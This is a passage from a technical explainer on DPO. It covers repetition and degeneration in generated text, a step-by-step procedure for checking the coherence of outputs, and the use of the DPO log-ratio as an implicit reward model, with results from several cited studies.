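Repetitive text has the highest log-probability and human writing the lowest. The contrastive score reverses this order, although sampled and human text score almost the same. The ratio works here because the amateur model is especially prone to repetition, so subtracting its log-probabilities penalises loops. The reference model in DPO is usually the SFT model, which is not especially prone to repetition compared with the policy, so the DPO ratio has no built-in penalty for loops.

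Holtzman and colleagues showed the same problem in GPT-2's output. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, kept repeating the same phrase. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the two largest GPT-2 models tended to stop immediately and write nothing. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense instead, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together hold a substantial share of the probability.

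Repetition was less frequent in a larger model but did not disappear. When Li and colleagues always took the most likely token, 71% of four-word sequences were repeats with GPT-2 XL and 40% with the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute the repetition to the training objective, which makes models assign too much probability to repeats and frequent words. They reduced repetition by adding a penalty to training, but perplexity stayed about the same, so measuring perplexity on a fixed set of texts would hardly have shown the improvement.

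These studies used base models from 2019 to 2022. Today's instruction-tuned models probably loop less often, but the production cases from 2025 show that the problem persists.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a better target for generated text, about the same perplexity as human text. Much higher perplexity suggests incoherence, and much lower perplexity suggests repetition.

Probability-based penalties during training don't fully solve the problem either. A researcher who trains adapters for steering reports that none of the three penalties they tried kept outputs coherent: a likelihood penalty, the same penalty with an entropy term, and a KL penalty.

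### A procedure for checking coherence

The only direct test is to generate text and examine it. Each of the following checks misses something, so they work best together.

1. Sample from the policy at the settings it will have in use, including the chat template, temperature, truncation and token limit. If none of 300 answers fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. Add a smaller set with the most likely token at every step, which brings out loops, and another with untruncated sampling at temperature 1, which brings out faults in unlikely tokens. These samples miss failures on kinds of prompts that the test set lacks and failures that appear only late in long conversations.

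2. Measure repetition in each answer. Li and colleagues compute diversity by dividing the number of distinct sequences by the total number, for sequences of two, three and four words, and multiplying the three results. A ten-word sentence repeated ten times scores about 0.001. Wang and colleagues flag a loop when the same ten tokens occur three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. That rule misses loops longer than about 50 tokens, and both measures miss an answer that keeps making the same point in new words. Gibberish can have a perfect diversity score, while code, tables and song lyrics repeat for good reason. Diversity also tends to fall as text gets longer, so compare answers cut to the same length.

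3. Record the length distribution, the share of empty answers and the share that run into the token limit. A jump in the last figure often means that the end-of-sequence token has lost probability. Length alone cannot distinguish a thorough answer from a loop, and an answer of normal length can still be nonsense.

4. Have a judge model or human readers rate fluency and coherence as separate questions. The two can diverge. On story prompts with GPT-2 XL, readers in the study by Li and colleagues found contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling in 64% of comparisons and less coherent in 32%. For fluency, they preferred nucleus sampling by 49% to 40%. An overall win rate would mix these qualities with helpfulness and accuracy.

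A judge model may miss faults that it tends to produce itself, and length and confident wording may affect its scores. One way to test it is to add answers with shuffled sentences, a repeated paragraph or a missing ending, and count how many it flags. Human readers are slower, so they check fewer answers. If 0.5% of answers are broken, a reader who checks 200 has a 37% chance of seeing no broken ones.

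5. Compute perplexity under a third model, preferably from another family. The policy's own perplexity is a poor check because the policy chose those tokens, and the reference shares most of its habits. Compare the result with the perplexity of good human answers to similar prompts, and investigate values well above or well below that level. In the table above, repetitive text has a perplexity of 2.2 and human text one of 24.5, so a rule that lower is better would select the loops. Perplexity also misses fluent text that is false or beside the point, and it can penalise correct answers on specialised subjects.

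6. Generate answers from the reference model to the same prompts at the same settings, and repeat every measurement. This separates the effect of DPO from faults that were already there. But a comparison with the reference cancels shared faults, just as the ratio does. If both models loop in 10% of answers, the difference is zero and both are still broken, so report the absolute rates as well.

Measuring the similarity between the prompt and the answer takes little compute and is a useful additional check for answers that leave the topic. It cannot replace the other checks, because an answer that repeats one relevant sentence stays on topic. In the decoding comparison, text made of the most likely tokens had a higher similarity score than text from nucleus sampling, even though its diversity was only 0.02.

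The combination of results usually points to the kind of failure. Levels are relative to the reference's answers.

| Repetition | Perplexity under a third model | Other signs | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| much higher | much lower | more answers reach the token limit | loops |
| lower | much higher | readers rate fluency as poor | gibberish, often from unlikely tokens |
| similar | similar | readers rate coherence as poor | fluent text that loses the thread or ignores the prompt |
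| slightly higher | lower | answers to different prompts resemble each other | generic writing |
| similar at first, then rising | similar at first, then falling | answers continue after they are complete | the end-of-sequence token has become too unlikely |

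## Using the ratio to score responses

The log-ratio can help to choose between several fluent answers, although a high ratio is not evidence that a response is coherent. The four log-probabilities that DPO compares in training can also rank new responses, so a DPO-trained model and its reference together form what researchers call an implicit reward model, which needs no further training. An explicit reward model, the kind RLHF uses, is a language model with an extra output layer that turns the prompt and response into a single number.

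### What makes two scores comparable

A response's score is its implicit reward. Ranking responses does not require knowing β, because β scales all the scores equally. β matters only for converting the difference between two scores into a predicted probability of preference.

Two responses' scores can be compared only if the prompt is the same, because DPO leaves an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. Both scores also need to be either summed or averaged over tokens, preferably matching training, since sums and means can rank a pair in opposite orders.

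The reference has to be the one from training. Suppose DPO started from an SFT model, but someone scores responses against the base model. The log-ratio then has two parts:

log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] + log[ π_SFT(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ].

The second part measures what SFT changed, which does not depend on the preference labels. In the running example, if the base model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −33 and −15, their log-ratios become +3 and +7 instead of +4 and +2, and the ranking reverses.

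### Scoring without the reference

The reference may be unavailable, for example because a developer has published only the final model. Dropping its term leaves β · log π(y|x). At DPO's optimum, apart from a constant for each prompt, this equals

r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y|x).

Scoring a response by the policy's log-probability alone mixes its reward with how likely it was before preference training. In the running example, the reference model gives the rejected response a higher log-probability, and the difference is worth 2.4 units of reward at β = 0.1. The chosen response's reward is only 0.2 higher, so the policy's log-probability, scaled by β, is 2.2 higher for the rejected response.

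In Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments with mistral-7b at β = 0.1, the model ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly with the reference model but only 49.5% without it, no better than chance. The gap was much smaller at β = 0.005, because that policy had moved much further from its reference.

If the exact reference model is unavailable, the closest published ancestor of the trained model is a reasonable substitute. The scores will then also reflect any training between that ancestor and the exact reference, so they need checking on labelled pairs. A model trained with SimPO or another reference-free objective can be scored without a reference, because its loss does not use one.

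### Accuracy compared with explicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

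Two further tests with Gemma 2B each changed one thing. In one, Llama 3 models wrote new responses to familiar kinds of prompt. In the other, a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. The explicit model was more accurate in both.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a similar comparison with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each implicit model and its explicit counterpart from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They trained one group of models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the UltraFeedback test responses. The table shows average accuracies in per cent, with a tie counting as half. RewardBench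 is a standard benchmark for reward models.

| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
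| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models generalize worse than explicit ones to new wording, but as well or better to new subjects. After training on chat data, the implicit models did much better than the explicit ones on RewardBench mathematics and code.

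The chat results less clearly support the claim about wording. The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on both the original responses and the paraphrases, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for both kinds. Translation lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models but only about 3 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that held-out responses already use new wording, so the weakness shows up before any paraphrasing. This is plausible, but lower accuracy on ordinary test pairs could have other causes.

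The RewardBench mathematics row gives stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models scored 97.2% on held-out RewardMATH pairs but only 51.5% on mathematics pairs from the other source, where the explicit models scored 98.8%. Implicit models trained on chat did better on those same pairs, so the ones trained on RewardMATH had evidently learned something specific to how its solutions are written.

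The gap on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs is also much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found within a dataset. The small training set may explain this. Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, until both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. The DPO models of Liu, Liu and Cohan, trained on about 64,000 pairs, reached 72–77% accuracy on similar data. A full DPO run would therefore probably score higher than 64.6%.

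The two studies tested different kinds of change, which may be why they seem to disagree about new subjects. Moving from chat to code changes the task, while moving from Reddit posts to news articles does not. Lin and colleagues list code generation and reasoning among the applications their work leaves out. Neither study explains why the implicit models did so well on code.

### Does a scorer have to be able to write the answer?

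One explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model seems to need to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, because raising a response's score also raises its probability under the policy. Writing a correct proof, for example, is usually harder than checking one. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture but do not test it.

Razin and colleagues prove that scoring does not require this ability. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response to a prompt at least δ above every incorrect one. They construct such a verifier by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling lowers all log-ratios by the same amount, so each correct response has an implicit reward exactly δ above each incorrect one. The total probability of correct responses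 grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

Suppose the reference answers correctly once in a million attempts. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the new policy is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to answer correctly. The ratio between the two ranks every pair correctly, yet the policy answers correctly only about once in 135,000 attempts.

The bound is very loose for large margins. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 allows a factor of about 10^43. The argument still holds because perfect ranking needs only a positive margin, however small. However, the theorem does not show that training would find such a policy.

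Razin and colleagues tested this using Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a Hamiltonian cycle quickly in every large network. The researchers generated 1,000 training and 200 test networks of ten points, each with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia 1B.

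The implicit and explicit models both ranked all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit model's was 0.980. When the researchers sampled one answer per network from the implicit model's policy, none of the answers was a valid cycle.

The recipe has no SFT stage, so the policy may have failed partly because it had not learned the answer format. The rejected orders may also have been easy to spot. If the researchers drew them at random, a typical one would contain about six steps between unconnected points. Even with these caveats, the rival explanation fails, because the model scored answers almost perfectly without being able to produce one. The difficulty of generating answers may still help explain why DPO-trained models sometimes lag behind models trained with RLHF, but that concerns the text they generate, not the accuracy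 of their scores.

### Why the exact tokens matter

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. A language model turns text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, which reflects much of the meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score directly from the hidden representation of the whole text. The training step raises a new response's score if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's, even if the new response shares no words with the chosen one.

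In an implicit reward model, the effect passes through the probabilities of individual tokens. Take one token from the chosen training response and one from the new response. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the pair's contribution is proportional to the similarity of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by

ρ = s − p − q + o.

Here s is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The terms p and q are the probabilities the model gives to each token in the other's position. The last term, o, measures how much the two predictions overlap. To compute it, we multiply each vocabulary token's two probabilities and add up the products.

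Suppose that in both positions the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens. Then o is 0.32. If the chosen response contains "yes", ρ is +0.52 for another "yes", −0.48 for "sure" and −0.08 for a token that makes no sense there. Training on "yes" therefore lowers the score of "sure" six times as much as that of the nonsensical token, since the two synonyms compete for the same probability.

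In a simplified case where the hidden representations stay fixed and every response is a single token, each DPO step changes only the output weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never occur in training therefore keep equal log-probability ratios, and accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their representations reflect the preference.

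Razin and colleagues tested the mechanism on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy was about 2%.

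A score near zero means that the implicit models consistently scored the wrong answer higher, but the wording of the test exaggerates this. The paraphrased chosen responses begin with "My response would be". In the training data, half of the rejected responses also begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, so training directly lowered the probability of the first token of every correct paraphrase. The scores still depend on particular tokens, but in a cruder way than through competition between synonyms, and a different set of paraphrases might have given a score closer to chance.

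Other tests narrow down the cause. The gap remained for implicit reward models without a reference, so subtracting the reference's log-probability does not explain it. It also remained when the explicit models used the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last. A third kind of reward model, which asks a language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, handled new wording better than the implicit models. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using a language model's probabilities in general.

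### Reading the ratio as credit for single tokens

A summed log-ratio is made up of one term per token, which suggests reading each term as that token's contribution to the quality of the answer. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive what the terms mean for an optimal policy. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added, then

β · log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

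V is the value of a partial text, roughly the reward the optimal policy can still expect from there, minus the KL penalty. A token's score is therefore its immediate reward plus the change in V it causes. In reinforcement learning, this sum is called the advantage.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with either of two methods for solving a problem, and everything after that choice is fixed. The first method leads to a correct answer with a reward of 1, and the second leads to a wrong answer with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the value at the start is log(0.5 · e + 0.5) = 0.62. The token that picks the first method scores +0.38, and the one that picks the second scores −0.62. Every later token, including the final result, scores zero because the choice of method already determines the reward.

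This reading requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to their end token. If a response is cut off, its total also includes the value of the text at the point where it stops. The policy must also be optimal, which training on a limited set of pairs does not guarantee. The DPO loss depends only on the total, so the chosen response's +4 in the running example could come from a single token or be spread over all 20.

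The evidence that real models assign credit sensibly is limited. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores of a Pythia 2.8B model after DPO changed mainly at the false details and little elsewhere. This result is qualitative and has a simpler possible explanation. If training makes the model slightly more confident everywhere, the least likely tokens lose the most log-probability, whether or not they are wrong. A stronger test would add errors to many summaries and check whether the ratio detects them more often than the policy's log-probability does.

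### Reading the ratio as the information that separates two models

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe the ratio as the information that turns the reference into the policy. Suppose the policy is what the reference becomes when we keep only responses with some property X, such as being safe. By Bayes' rule,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = P(X | y) / P(X),

where P(X | y) is the probability that response y has the property and P(X) is the share of the reference's responses that have it. If 80% of the reference's answers are safe, every safe answer becomes 1.25 times as likely and has a log-ratio of +0.22. An eloquent safe answer and a clumsy one get the same score, since the ratio depends only on the property that separates the two models.

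Won and colleagues show that such a property X can be constructed for any policy and reference model. This generality limits the description's usefulness, because X is whatever training changed, which may include a habit of writing longer answers. X need not match anything a person would call quality.

They also prove that the log-ratio is the only form of reward that lets preference training recover a target policy π*, provided that the data meet a strict condition. The chosen responses have to come from the reference and the rejected ones from a third distribution, π_l, that satisfies

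log π_ref(y|x) − log π_l(y|x) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + a constant.

The change in probabilities from the rejected responses' source to the reference must therefore be in the same direction as the change from the reference to the target. The formula also gives the ideal source of rejected responses, but a developer would need to know the target policy to use it. Most preference datasets come from judges comparing answers, so their rejected responses aren't guaranteed to meet this condition.

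In simulations built to meet the condition, DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and another variant. On real data, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with and without the reference term, using β from 0.02 to 0.2, and the version trained with the term scored higher on a separate reward model. They take this as a sign that real preferences describe a change from the reference. But Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the loss without a reference works best at a β of about 100, so the low β range probably disadvantaged that version.

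Won and colleagues extend the idea to likelihood displacement. They normalise the ratios to sum to 1 over all texts and measure the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is high when the distribution is spread widely. They argue that learning information with high entropy by this measure spreads the policy's probability more broadly, which makes the chosen responses less likely. On UltraFeedback, they estimate this entropy at 464 to 696 nats, compared with 375 for the reference model, and the chosen responses did become less likely.

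The argument assumes that any text nearly impossible under the reference also has almost no weight in the normalised ratio. The garbled string from the earlier example violates this assumption, because its log-ratio of +5 would give it 148 times the weight of the fluent answer.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of the ratio is ranking several answers to one prompt when the prompt and answers resemble the training data. Even then, the studies above found accuracies of only about 65–77% on UltraFeedback, so a single comparison is unreliable. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is the safer choice for chat and summaries if there is enough data and computing power to train one. For code, the implicit reward model may be better, and a test on a few hundred labelled pairs would settle which to use.

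An implicit reward model can also label new pairs for further rounds of DPO. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2B, which had a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 10.1 after the first round. Two more rounds raised the score to 11.1 when the implicit model labelled the pairs and to 13.9 when an explicit reward model did, almost four times the gain.

Searching hard for a high score is riskier than choosing among a few samples. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search to find summaries that a DPO-trained policy gives a high probability, which in theory amounts to searching for a high reward minus the KL penalty. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Contrastive decoding produces gibberish without its constraint, which suggests that searching for a high ratio alone would be even riskier.

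Implicit rewards are also less suitable for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that, after adjusting for scale, implicit reward models produce smaller gaps between responses' scores than explicit ones do, and earlier theoretical work links small gaps to slow learning.

The evidence does not support comparing scores across prompts. It therefore does not justify deleting every response in a dataset that scores below a fixed threshold, or concluding from average scores that a model handles one topic better than another. Margins do not have this problem, so developers can sort pairs by margin to find likely labelling errors, even if every pair has a different prompt.

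Implicit rewards from two DPO-trained models cannot show which model is better, because a larger reward may only mean that one model has moved further from its reference or that its developers used a larger β.

Comparing answers that differ in language, format or author requires a separate check. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy on a fixed test set can hide weaknesses that appear only when the input changes. Their method alters each test pair, for example by adding typos or changing the style, and compares the predicted preference probability before and after. It then tests whether the average drop is larger than expected by chance. This can reveal a problem before any ranking reverses. For an implicit reward model, the alterations should include paraphrasing, and β must stay the same because the predicted probabilities depend on it.
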